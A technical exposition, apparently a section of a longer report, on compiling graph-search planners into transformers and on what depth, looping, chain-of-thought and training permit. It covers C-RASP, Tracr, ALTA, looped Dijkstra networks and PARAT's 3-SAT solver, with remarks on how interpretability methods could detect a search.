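### A smaller language with an exact compiler

In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) object that RASP assumes abilities that standard transformers may not have, and that Tracr needs approximations and a length limit to get around this. The approximations hardly matter for the six-node planner, since the start token's unwanted share is around $10^{-23}$. The length limit matters more, as the 100-node example shows.

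The basic operation in their alternative, C-RASP, counts how many positions up to the current one satisfy a condition. C-RASP has no selectors that compare a query with a key. Programs can add, subtract and compare counts, take the smaller or larger of two, choose between them with a condition, and combine true-or-false values with "and" and "not". To check whether brackets match, for example, a program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position, then checks that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end.

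Yang and Chiang prove that every C-RASP program compiles exactly into a transformer with ordinary softmax attention, causal masking and layer normalization, for inputs of any length. The attention heads attend equally to all available positions, so they don't need extreme scores. At position $i$, such a head returns the count divided by $i + 1$, where the extra 1 is for the start token. Two counts at the same position have the same divisor, so the network can compare them without undoing the division. The construction stores every value twice with opposite signs. This keeps the mean of the vector at zero, so layer normalization can only rescale the vector.

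The six-node planner can also be written in C-RASP, but it needs a different design. C-RASP has no `indices`, so each token would have to name its node, with a separate version of the token for the goal. The last position could then count each of the six goal tokens to identify the goal. The program could do the rest of the computation at that position, with a separate true-or-false variable for each node in each round. For example, node 4 would be marked as reached if node 3, 4, 5 or 6 was reached in the round before. The program's final answer would be six true-or-false values, one for each possible next node, because C-RASP has no operation for copying a node number from another position.

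Such a planner would need attention only to read the goal, and the feed-forward layers would do the rest of the search. No attention head would contain the neighbour matrix $N$, even though the program would still spread distances over the same map. A detection method that looks for a map in the attention weights would therefore miss this one, although it would find the map in the Tracr version.

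## How much search fits into a fixed number of layers

The six-node planner runs three rounds of search for every goal, even when two would be enough. Neither Tracr nor C-RASP can add a layer during a run, so the builder has to decide beforehand how far to search. On larger maps, searching further requires more layers, wider vectors or more positions, depending on how the builder lays out the search.

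### One round per step

Each round of the planner extends the search by one link. Under Tracr's layering rule, each extra round adds two layers, or one if the builder arranges the operations more tightly. If the longest of a map's shortest routes takes 50 steps, the planner would need 103 layers, or 54 at best. The copies of `distance` from all the rounds would alone take up 1,377 dimensions at every position.

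Depth grows this fast because `near` lets a node attend only to itself and its neighbours. Standard graph neural networks have the same restriction, since they pass messages only along a graph's links. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) explains that these networks need a depth that grows polynomially with the size of a graph to determine whether it is connected. Transformers need only logarithmic depth, because attention can join any two positions, even if they aren't linked in the graph.

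### Doubling

Suppose that each node stores the set of nodes it can reach within a certain number of steps. Node 1 starts with {1, 2, 5}, which is itself and its neighbours. In one merge, it attends to every node in its set and adds their sets to its own. Node 2 contributes {1, 2, 3} and node 5 contributes {1, 4, 5}, so node 1 now has {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, everything within two steps. A second merge covers four steps and adds node 6. Ten merges would cover 1,024 steps. If $B_\ell(i,j)$ means that some route from $i$ to $j$ takes at most $2^\ell$ steps, a merge computes

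$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{for some } k,\; B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j)$$

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, used this rule to build a transformer that decides whether a route joins two nodes. For $n$ nodes it has $18 + 2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ layers. Most of the 18 fixed layers compute which nodes each position stands for, and each doubling takes two more. A chain of 100 nodes needs 32 layers, whereas the one-round-per-step planner would need 201. The comparison is only rough, because their network reads the map from its input and answers yes or no, while the planner has the map in its weights and outputs a next step. Their network also needs $n^3$ blank padding tokens, or a million for 100 nodes. By the formula, 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion nodes, but no computer could hold that much padding.

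Ma and Sojoudi (2026) give a more compact version in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*. Their network stores the sets at the positions that list the links, in vectors whose length is proportional to the number of nodes. With $k \ge 3$ layers, it looks $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, so ten layers reach 129 steps. Ma and Sojoudi checked the proofs by computer in Lean.

Attention can even triple the reach with each layer. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer in which a node attends to every node whose set overlaps with its own. Node 1's set {1, 2, 5} shares node 5 with node 4's set {3, 4, 5, 6}, so node 1 copies node 4's set and reaches node 6, three steps away, in a single layer. They proved that $L$ such layers can handle distances up to $3^L$, and that no choice of non-negative weights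 can handle every graph with longer distances.

Adding layers to Ma and Sojoudi's network can make it choose a longer route. The network tests whether each neighbour is close enough to the goal and takes the lowest-numbered one that passes. Suppose the traveller is at node 1 and the goal is node 4. With three layers, the network searches two steps ahead and only node 5 passes, so the traveller goes 1, 5, 4. With four layers, it searches three steps ahead and node 2 also passes, so the traveller goes 1, 2, 3, 4. Ma and Sojoudi point out that their test doesn't select shortest paths. One remedy is to store distances instead of sets, but each merge then has to find a minimum, which takes extra layers in RASP.

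Tracr is badly suited to doubling because its categorical encoding would need one dimension for every possible set of nodes, which means 64 dimensions for a graph with six nodes and about $10^{30}$ for a graph with a hundred. Someone setting the weights by hand can instead use one dimension per node, with a value of 1 if the node is in the set.

Doubling counts as search during the run only if the map is part of the input. If the map is fixed, as in the six-node planner, the reachable sets are the same for every goal, so the builder can work them out in advance and compile a selector each for "within one step", "within two" and "within three". Three attention heads in a single layer would then find all the distances. But this is the network with stored distances from the first section, and most of the search happens during compilation.

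### Listing whole plans

The remaining layout gives each plan its own position. With four actions, there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ five-step plans and $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ ten-step plans. At each position, the feed-forward layers trace the plan through the map, using one lookup per step, and record how many steps it takes to reach the goal. The counting method from the RASP section then finds the best plan and copies its first action to the output. Attention compares every plan with every other, so five-step plans require about a million comparisons and ten-step plans about 1.1 trillion.

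No node on the six-node map has more than three links, so each node has at most four actions, counting "stay", and the $4^3 = 64$ three-action plans cover every shortest route. From node 1 with goal 4, the four best plans move to node 5 and then to node 4, and differ only in the third action, which makes no difference once the plan has reached the goal. All four start with the move to node 5, so averaging their first moves still gives the right answer.

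Listing plans saves no depth if the network follows each one action by action. It would save depth if each position listed the nodes on a route instead, because the network could then check all the links at once. Either way, the number of positions explodes:

| Layout | Routes of up to 10 steps | Routes of up to 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One round per step | 10 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
| Doubling | 4 merges | 10 merges |
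| Listing plans (four actions) | 1,048,576 plans | about $10^{602}$ plans |

Listing plans uses the most resources, and it also fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer most literally. A researcher could point to the position of the rejected plan 2, 3, 4 in such a network and read off its score of three steps. The one-round-per-step planner scores only next steps. Doubling is further from the definition, since the merges would be the same for any goal. In Merrill and Sabharwal's network, only the last layer uses the goal, to look up one finished answer, so a detector would find no influence of the goal in the merging layers.

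### What is proved about fixed depth

Complexity theory describes how these requirements must grow with the length of the input. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed and their number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. The circuits use "and", "or" and "not" gates, plus threshold gates, which check whether at least a given number of their inputs are on.

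Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC$^0$, assuming that for $n$ input tokens its numbers have on the order of $\log n$ bits, about enough to number the positions. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the limit to far more precision than any practical network has. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper on depth shows that the limit still holds when the network is widened or its input is padded, as long as width and padding grow only polynomially. The number of plans grows exponentially with plan length, so this result doesn't cover a network with room to list them all.

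The limit is also exact, at least for transformers with enough padding. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that such transformers can solve every problem in TC0, under a slightly idealized form of attention. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) extended this to ordinary softmax attention in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* and found that precision matters more than width. If the number of bits of precision stays fixed as inputs grow, padded transformers can solve only the problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no threshold gates and can't take a majority vote. These transformers can still perform the planner's basic operation, because a round of spreading needs only an "or" over the neighbours.

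None of this rules out a fixed-depth transformer that finds routes on maps of any size. Reachability, the question of whether a route exists, is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows only logarithmically with the input size. Researchers commonly conjecture that some of those problems lie outside TC0. If so, fixed depth isn't enough for reachability; otherwise, some unknown fixed-depth construction might work. Logarithmic depth is enough, because Merrill and Sabharwal's network solves reachability at that depth by repeating the same two layers. The next section covers this repetition.

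The limit is firmer for more general planning, where the input describes a situation as a list of facts and each action changes some of them. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow about a million situations, so the input can describe a map far larger than itself. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* lists this kind of planning among the problems that fixed-depth transformers can't solve exactly. This limit doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. The problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and theorists have proved that some of those problems can't be solved with logarithmic memory, which is enough for everything in TC0.

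All these limits concern inputs that grow without bound, as Merrill and Sabharwal stress. They don't restrict a planner for six nodes, which could store its 30 answers in a table. They mainly give builders a reason not to expect a fixed number of layers to work on ever larger maps.

### Which layout training finds

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on graph search and examined which algorithm they had learned. Each input gave a start node, a goal node and the one-way links of a graph without cycles, and the transformer had to output the next node on a route to the goal. The main transformers had six layers, with one attention head per layer, and trained on 883 million generated examples with at most 41 nodes.

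How well the network searched depended heavily on its training examples. Randomly generated graphs rarely require searching more than one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did badly when deeper searches were needed. Saparov and colleagues therefore built a balanced training set in which every search depth up to 20 was equally common and shortcuts did not help. A network trained on this set was nearly perfect at all of these depths. A network trained only on depths up to 12 scored 99% at depth 13 and 96% at depth 14, but 67% at depth 16.

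To identify the algorithm, they altered individual attention weights and parts of the input and measured the effects. They call the algorithm they found path merging. Each node stores the set of nodes it can reach, or of nodes that can reach it, and each layer merges sets. In the network trained on all 20 depths, between 92% and 99% of the examples at each depth fitted this algorithm, compared with at most 5% in an untrained network. Path merging is a less regular form of the doubling layout, since only 69% to 86% of the merges combined the largest sets available. The network had more layers than it needed, so not every merge had to be as large as possible.

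Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, they found no clear relation between a network's size, from 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters, and the amount of training it needed. They left open whether much larger networks would do better. By the constructions above, a few layers of merging are enough for graphs of this size, so the difficulty probably lies in finding the weights by training.

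Ye and colleagues found one cause of such failures. Their two-layer transformers learned to predict almost perfectly which nodes were connected in random 20-node graphs, but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of ten nodes. Nodes in the same chain are at most nine steps apart, which two layers can handle. But some training graphs had connected nodes too far apart for the networks to handle, and training on them rewarded the shortcut of guessing that two nodes are connected if both have many links. Networks trained without graphs with these longer distances handled the chains too.

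In a follow-up, *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) found a different algorithm. They used star-shaped graphs, in which several equally long branches leave the start and the goal lies at the end of one. They trained each network on a single search depth, so it couldn't build up from easier cases as Saparov and colleagues' networks could. A small eight-layer transformer learned to search three steps ahead but not four. Fine-tuned versions of the language models GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps, and GPT-5.4, with only a few examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off, reached seven. When the small transformer succeeded, its attention mostly followed the links from the goal back to the start. This is closer to the one-round-per-step planner, which also works outwards from the goal but spreads along all links at once.

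After training on five-step problems, GPT-4o still performed above chance at eight or nine steps, although training it directly on six-step problems failed. Xu and colleagues conclude that executing a deep search is easier than discovering one. Compiling a search removes the need to discover it through training, so a builder can compile deeper searches than training would find.

Of the three layouts, doubling therefore most resembles what transformers learned when trained on a mix of search depths. None of these studies found a network that lists whole plans. Compiling such a network gives the clearest example of an optimizer, but a detector that succeeds on it may depend on stored plans and scores that a path-merging network doesn't have.

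## Looping the layers to search for longer

Merrill and Sabharwal's doubling network searches further by repeating the same two layers. A looped transformer repeats all its layers, with the same weights, using each pass's output as the next pass's input. The builder compiles only one round of search, and the number of rounds can depend on the map and the goal. The limits on fixed depth still apply to each pass, but not to a loop whose number of passes grows with the input.

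A loop needs a stopping condition. The simplest is a maximum number of passes, which the user can change without recompiling. Alternatively, the network can compute a flag, such as "every node has an answer", and ordinary code outside the network can check it after each pass and end the run once the flag is on.

### A compiler for repeated layers

Tracr cannot express such a loop. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a language and a compiler that can. An ALTA program consists of variables, attention heads and a function for the feed-forward layer. A variable has one value per position, like an s-op, but each pass can overwrite it. Its starting value comes from the token, the position number or a constant. Each head has a query, a key and a value variable, and each position attends to the positions whose key equals its query.

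One of their programs computes parity, which is whether a list of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. Every position has a bit called `parity`, which starts as the input, and a bit called `done`, which starts as 1 only at the first position. Two heads fetch these bits from the position to the left. If that position is done and the current one isn't, the feed-forward layer combines the two parities and marks the current position as done. On the input [1, 0, 1], the parities become [1, 1, 1] after one pass and [1, 1, 0] after two. The 0 in the last position means the number of ones is even.

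The compiler represents the feed-forward function as transition rules. Each rule lists some conditions and changes one variable if they all hold. One of the parity rules is

$$\text{done}=0,\ \text{done\_left}=1,\ \text{parity\_left}=1,\ \text{parity}=0 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{parity becomes } 1$$

Each rule takes one hidden unit. The unit subtracts $N-1$ from the sum of the rule's $N$ conditions, which extends Tracr's test for pairs of values to $N$ conditions. The second matrix then moves the 1 from the dimension for "parity is 0" to the one for "parity is 1". Parity needs seven rules, four of which only clear the heads' outputs, because the next pass has to write to the same dimensions.

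A set of rules can be far smaller than one of Tracr's full lookup tables. Suppose a network must check whether five letters form one of 1,000 known words. A full table needs $26^5$ entries, almost 12 million, while 1,000 rules, one per word, are enough.

ALTA's main target is the Universal Transformer, a 2019 design that applies one layer repeatedly and lets the number of repetitions depend on the input. The program names a variable and the value that means "finished", such as `done` and 1. Like Tracr, ALTA leaves out layer normalization. Shaw and colleagues compiled these programs, among others:

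| Program | Rules | Heads | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 7 | 2 | one fewer than the input length |
| Addition | 884 | 6 | digits in the longer number, plus 2 |
| SCAN | under 2,000 | 13 | up to 512 |

SCAN is a benchmark for translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program for this task has more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations of values, too many for a full lookup table. The compiled network solved every example. The addition network was also correct on every number tested, up to 50 digits.

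### The six-node planner as one repeated rule

In ALTA, the planner can follow the same pattern as parity. Each node has a bit, `done`, which starts as 1 only at the goal, and a variable, `next`, which starts as the node's own number. Three heads fetch `done` from up to three neighbours. The feed-forward function is then:

```python
NEIGHBOURS = {1: [2, 5], 2: [1, 3], 3: [2, 4],
              4: [3, 5, 6], 5: [1, 4], 6: [4]}

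def ffn_fn(z):
    if not z["done"]:
        for k, neighbour in enumerate(NEIGHBOURS[z["next"]], start=1):
            if z[f"done_{k}"]:
                z["next"] = neighbour
                z["done"] = 1
                break
```

This is a sketch, and a real program would number the nodes from 0. With goal 4, `next` starts as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. After one pass, nodes 3, 5 and 6 point to node 4. After the second, node 1 points to node 5 and node 2 points to node 3, so `next` is 5, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, the same answer as before. All nodes are now done, so the loop stops. Goals 3, 4 and 5 take two passes, and goals 1, 2 and 6 take three.

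The function needs 21 rules: 12 for `next` (one for each direction of each link), three for `done`, and six to clear the heads' outputs. A lookup table over the same five variables would have 96 entries. The residual stream needs 38 dimensions: 8 for `done` and `next`, 6 for the node's number, 18 for its neighbours' numbers, and 6 for the heads' outputs.

| | Unrolled in Tracr | Looped in ALTA |
|---|---|---|
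| Layers with their own weights | 9 | 1 |
| Layers run per input | 9 | 2 or 3 |
| Dimensions | 79 | 38 |
| Layers if the longest route has 50 steps | 103 | 1, run up to 50 times |

Looping accounts for only part of the difference. The new program records the next step as soon as the signal arrives, so it doesn't need `distance` or `place`. An unrolled copy of the same rule would take three layers. The new rule also breaks ties by checking the neighbours in a fixed order, so it would work on the ring of four nodes where the RASP version failed.

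The main change for detection is that no variable holds a distance. A node's distance is the number of the pass in which its `done` bit turns to 1. A researcher who examined only the final vectors would find the next steps but not the order in which the search reached the nodes. If the input contained no goal, no bit would ever change and the loop would run forever, so even this small planner needs a maximum number of passes.

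### Programs that training does not find

Shaw and colleagues also trained transformers on parity, using lists of up to 20 digits. All eight versions were perfect at those lengths, but on lists with more than 20 ones they scored between 48% and 52%, about the same as guessing. Some had 40 layers with shared weights, which is enough to run the sequential program on such lists, but they behaved like a different ALTA program, which counts the ones in a single layer and looks up whether the count is even. That lookup has no entries for counts that never occurred in training.

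On SCAN, the trained networks never got more than 13% right on the hardest tests, even with 512 layers. The parity shortcut takes 31 rules for lists of up to 20 digits and the sequential program takes 7, so training did not favour the program with fewer rules. Shaw and colleagues suspect that it favours algorithms that need fewer layers. If so, training may also produce a shallow shortcut instead of a long looped search when the shortcut fits the examples.

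One way to check whether the training examples could teach a program at all is to delete every rule the examples never use and see whether the rest still works on new inputs. In the six-node planner, the rule that sends node 4 to node 6 applies only when the goal is 6, so a training set without that goal doesn't determine the rule. Training may still fail to find a program that passes this check. The sequential parity program passes if its heads find the left neighbour by relative position, and a feed-forward layer trained on the program's intermediate values learned it perfectly, but training on inputs and answers alone did not find it.

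### A computer that runs one instruction per pass

*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput et al., 2023) puts the program in the input sequence instead of the weights. The sequence has separate regions for commands, memory and a scratchpad, which stores intermediate results. The scratchpad also holds a program counter, the address of the next command. Addresses are binary numbers written with −1 in place of 0. With eight positions, address 5 is (1, −1, 1), whose dot product with itself is 3 and with any other address is at most 1. An attention head can therefore find the next command by comparing the counter with every address.

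The machine needs only one instruction, SUBLEQ, which takes three addresses $a$, $b$ and $c$:

$$\text{mem}[b] \leftarrow \text{mem}[b] - \text{mem}[a]; \quad \text{if } \text{mem}[b] \le 0, \text{ go to } c$$

Otherwise it continues with the next command. With unlimited memory, this instruction is enough to write any computer program. One pass through nine layers, each with two attention heads, fetches a command and its data, subtracts, stores the result and updates the counter. A longer program needs a longer input and slightly wider vectors, but no extra layers. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) builds the same instruction without attention, using 23 feed-forward layers.

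Writing a planner in SUBLEQ would be tedious. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) extends the design to 22 instructions in eight layers and adds a compiler for a subset of C. The loop stops when the program counter reaches zero. One demonstration is a 284-instruction Sudoku solver that uses backtracking. It enters a digit, continues, and removes the digit if it leads to a contradiction, which makes it a much clearer case of search than the six-node planner.

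But the same weights also run a sorting program and the game Snake. Someone who examined only the weights would find a machine for executing instructions, with no trace of Sudoku or search, because the search procedure is in the input along with the data. Such a network would be a useful known case for testing whether a method can detect a search that exists only in the activations.

### Dijkstra's algorithm in 17 layers

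In *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2024) put the algorithm in the weights and kept the graph outside them. Their main example is Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest routes from a start node to all others when links have different lengths. The algorithm stores the shortest distance found so far for each node. It repeatedly visits the unvisited node nearest to the start and checks whether going through that node shortens the route to any of its neighbours.

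The input matrix $X$ has one row for each node and a top row for values that concern the whole graph. In simplified form, with node 4 as the start and every link of length 1, it looks like this after the first visit:

$$X = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & p_4 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ p_1 & 0 & 0 & L & 1 & 0 \\ p_2 & 0 & 0 & L & 2 & 0 \\ p_3 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 4 & 0 \\ p_4 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 4 & 1 \\ p_5 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 4 & 0 \\ p_6 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 4 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

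The columns hold each node's position code, the code of the current node, the stopping flag, the distances, the previous node on the route and whether the node has been visited. $L$ is a large number that means "not reached yet". The full matrix also has constant columns and a scratchpad.

To compare two columns, the network uses two units with the function $\phi$, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

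$$(x < y) \approx \frac{\phi(y-x) - \phi(y-x-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, comparing 2 with 3 gives $(1 - 0.99)/0.01 = 1$, and comparing 3 with 3 gives 0. A positive difference smaller than $\varepsilon$ gives a fraction, which is neither true nor false. The feed-forward layer makes this comparison in every row at once.

The unusual part is how the network reads the graph. Some attention heads multiply their result by the adjacency matrix $\tilde{A}$, a table of link lengths with an extra row and column of zeros to match $X$:

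$$\tilde{A}\,\sigma\!\left(X W_Q W_K^\top X^\top\right) X W_V$$

Here $\sigma$ gives all attention to the highest score and splits it evenly between ties. The head matches the current node's code in the top row with the same code further down, which marks that node's row. Multiplying by $\tilde{A}$ then gives each node's row the length of its link to the current node. If the current node is 4, the rows for nodes 1 to 6 receive 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.

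Each of the 17 steps in a pass takes one layer, and three heads per layer are enough:

| Layers | What they do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hide visited nodes by giving them a very large distance |
| 2–8 | Check one more node in the scan for the smallest distance |
| 9 | If the scan is complete, make its result the current node |
| 10–12 | Read the links, mark non-neighbours and add up the new distances |
| 13–15 | Compare new and stored distances, and keep valid improvements |
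| 16–17 | Mark the node as visited and set the flag if none are left |

Each pass checks only one node for the minimum, so choosing a node takes six passes on the six-node map. Visiting all six takes 36 passes, or 612 layers run one after another, compared with two or three for the ALTA planner. But the same weights work for graphs of different sizes. The published pseudocode sets the start node's "visited" entry to 0, apparently by mistake, when it should set the node's distance to 0.

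Breadth-first search also takes 17 layers and depth-first search takes 15, again with three heads. Both reuse the scan for the minimum, with priority numbers in place of distances. The numbers increase with each visit in breadth-first search, so the network visits the nodes it discovered first, and decrease in depth-first search, so it visits the newest one. Breadth-first search also needs a second stopping condition for graphs with unreachable nodes, which stops the search once it has visited every node it has discovered.

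### The looped networks as planners

Dijkstra's algorithm has a start node but no target. To use the network as a planner on a map with two-way links, the user can enter the goal as the start. With node 4 as the start, the "previous node" column ends as 5, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, which matches the six-node planner's output. One-way links would require the transposed adjacency matrix.

| | Map | Search procedure | Goal |
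|---|---|---|---|
| Six-node planner in ALTA | weights | weights | input |
| SUBLEQ machine | input | input | input |
| Looped Dijkstra | separate matrix | weights | input, as the start node |

The looped Dijkstra network is more plausibly an optimizer than the six-node planner, because it evaluates and rejects an alternative during the run. When it visits node 1, it calculates that node 2 is three steps from node 4 by that route, compares this with the stored distance of two, and keeps the shorter route. Its map is also easy to replace, so researchers can test the same search on many graphs.

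The network is less convincing as a model of a trained transformer. The query, key and value matrices, the residual stream and most of the heads are standard, apart from the all-or-nothing attention. The other heads multiply by $\tilde{A}$, which gives the network direct access to a correct map that a language model would have to store in its weights or read from its input. A method that finds the map in this network may only have found the extra matrix. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning for Hypergraphs with Looped Transformers* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) keeps this kind of head and extends the design to graphs whose links can join more than two nodes.

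The weights don't grow with the graph, but numerical precision limits how large the graph can be. The position codes are points on a circle separated by an angle $\hat\delta$, so at most $\lfloor 2\pi/\hat\delta \rfloor$ nodes fit. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis used an angle of about 0.01 in their tests, which allows 628 nodes. At that spacing, a code's dot product with itself is 1 and its dot product with the next code is 0.99995, so ordinary softmax can tell them apart only if the scores are multiplied by a very large number. Distances must also stay below a fixed maximum, which was 100,000 in the tests. With extra rounding steps, every answer was correct on graphs of up to 64 nodes. If a graph exceeds the node or distance limit, the network may give wrong routes or never set its stopping flag.

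The sharp steps that make these networks exact also make them hard to learn. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis added noise of about one ten-millionth to the correct weights of the part that chooses between two values. None of the training methods they tried recovered them.

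## Running the search through generated tokens

A language model generates one token per forward pass and adds it to the input for the next pass. Besides adding layers or looping them, builders can therefore get more steps by having the network write each step of its search as a token and read it back in later passes. Researchers call the tokens a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. The layers stay the same, and the number of sequential steps grows with the number of tokens.

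On the six-node map, a network could write out a depth-first search, which follows one route until it gets stuck and then returns to the last node with an untried link. With start 1 and goal 6, and trying neighbours in numerical order, it would write:

`1 2 3 4 5 back 6`

At node 4, the network tries node 5 first. Both neighbours of node 5 are already on the route, so the network backtracks by writing "back" and trying node 6 instead. Leaving out the dead end, the route is 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, one step longer than the shortest. The network can't erase the 5 from its input, so later passes have to treat "back" as cancelling it.

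### A network that solves logic puzzles by backtracking

Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, built such a network for 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses with at most three literals each, where a literal is a variable or its negation. A clause is true if at least one of its literals is true. The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Here is a small example with four clauses:

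$$(\lnot x_1 \lor x_2)\land(\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor x_3)\land(\lnot x_1\lor\lnot x_3)\land(x_1\lor x_2\lor x_3)$$

Suppose the network first assumes that $x_1$ is true. The first clause then forces $x_2$ to be true, and the third forces $x_3$ to be false. This makes every literal in the second clause false, so the network backtracks and makes $x_1$ false. Next it assumes that $x_2$ is true, which satisfies the remaining clause, and it writes "SAT", for satisfiable. If it reached a conflict with no assumption left to undo, it would write "UNSAT".

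The network encodes clauses as vectors so that it can check them with attention. With $p$ variables, each vector has $2p$ entries, one for each variable followed by one for each negation. The first clause above becomes $E(C_1) = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0)$, with ones for $x_2$ and $\lnot x_1$. The network encodes a partial assignment $A$, the choices made so far, in the same way, so "$x_1$ is true" becomes $E(A) = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$. A second vector, $N(A)$, marks the literals that are not yet false. In this example, $N(A) = (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1)$ because only $\lnot x_1$ is false.

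The dot product $E(C_i) \cdot N(A)$ then counts the literals in clause $i$ that are true or could still become true. A count of 0 means a conflict. A count of 1 means that the one remaining literal has to be true. These are the counts for the example:

| Assignment so far | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Clause 4 | What the network writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Assume $x_1$ |
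| $x_1$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | $x_2$, then $\lnot x_3$ |
| $x_1, x_2, \lnot x_3$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Backtrack |
| $\lnot x_1$ | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Assume $x_2$ |
| $\lnot x_1, x_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | SAT |

The last row requires a separate check. The formula is satisfied when every clause contains a literal that is already true, i.e. when $E(C_i) \cdot E(A) \geq 1$ for every clause $C_i$.

Attention calculates these dot products for all clauses at once. To detect a conflict, a head gives lower counts higher scores, so the clause with the lowest count gets nearly all the attention. If there is no conflict, the clauses with a count of 1 share the attention equally, and the head returns the average of their vectors. In the second row of the table, clauses 1 and 3 average to $(0, 0.5, 0, 1, 0, 0.5)$. The feed-forward layer turns every positive entry into 1, as in the six-node planner's `spread`, and removes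 the variables that already have a value. This leaves the two deductions, $x_2$ and $\lnot x_3$.

To find the current assignment, the network adds up the vectors of all tokens since the last backtrack, so after each backtrack it has to repeat the choices it keeps. It picks the next token from a list of rules in order of priority: write "SAT" if every clause is true, backtrack if there is a conflict and an assumption to undo, and so on.

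### How many tokens the search takes

Pan and colleagues proved that, for any maximum number of variables $p$ and clauses $c$, a transformer with seven layers and five attention heads per layer can decide every 3-SAT formula within those limits. It generates at most $p \cdot 2^{p+1}$ tokens. This limit doesn't depend on $c$, because each forward pass checks every clause. The vector width grows in proportion to $p$, and the number of parameters in proportion to $p^2$.

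For 20 variables, the limit is about 42 million tokens. The formulas in the tests needed far fewer, at most $8p \cdot 2^{0.08p}$, or about 485 for 20 variables. Listing every assignment, as in the layout that gives each plan its own position, would require more than a million positions. Backtracking avoids checking most assignments because a single deduction can rule out many at once. Some formulas may still need exponentially many tokens, since 3-SAT is NP-complete and every known method takes exponential time on the hardest cases.

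The proof gives a different network for each maximum formula size, so handling larger formulas requires compiling a new network, as with Tracr's fixed input length.

### PARAT

To build the network, Pan and colleagues wrote a compiler called PARAT, short for ParametricTransformer. PARAT programs look like Python code that uses NumPy, a library for calculating with arrays. Each variable is a table with one row per token and any number of columns. A program can add, subtract and multiply these tables, pick out rows or columns, and call functions from a fixed library. It can't contain loops or branches that depend on the values in the tables. The compiled network outputs the same next token as the program does when run in Python.

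PARAT networks can multiply two values exactly because their feed-forward layers set negative numbers in one half of the hidden units to zero, then multiply that half by the other. Tracr's layers don't have this multiplication step, so they use lookup tables instead.

Pan and colleagues say that PARAT has practical advantages over Tracr for complex constructions, and the 3-SAT network shows one of them. PARAT uses 40 dimensions to represent a partial assignment of 20 variables, one for each literal. Tracr's categorical encoding would need $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, because every variable can be true, false or unassigned. A Tracr programmer could store each variable separately, but would then have to combine many selectors to check a clause. PARAT's disadvantage is that researchers can't look up a whole assignment in a single dimension.

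The compiled network handled up to 20 variables and 88 clauses. Pan and colleagues tested it on 51 sets of 2,000 random formulas, with 4 to 20 variables, and it answered all 102,000 correctly. To make guessing difficult, they kept the ratio of clauses to variables near the point where satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas are about equally likely, since random formulas with few clauses per variable are usually satisfiable and those with many usually aren't. For the same reason, one third of the sets consisted of pairs that differed in a single literal, one satisfiable and one not.

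These results depend on sharp attention, which PARAT, like Tracr, produces by multiplying the attention scores by a constant. On the paired formulas, accuracy was perfect when the constant was at least 17.5. It fell with smaller constants, especially for formulas with more variables, probably because they also have more clauses and the small unwanted shares of attention add up.

### Training on the same kind of search

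Pan and colleagues also trained transformers of 70 million and 160 million parameters to write out such searches. An ordinary program produced the training examples, which included every assumption, deduction and backtrack as well as the final answers. Each training set had 500,000 formulas, with either 6 to 10 variables or 11 to 15.

The networks gave the right answer for at least 99.1% of formulas in every test within the range they had trained on, even when the test formulas came from a different random distribution. Between 86% and 99% of the searches followed the rules at every token, so some right answers came from faulty searches.

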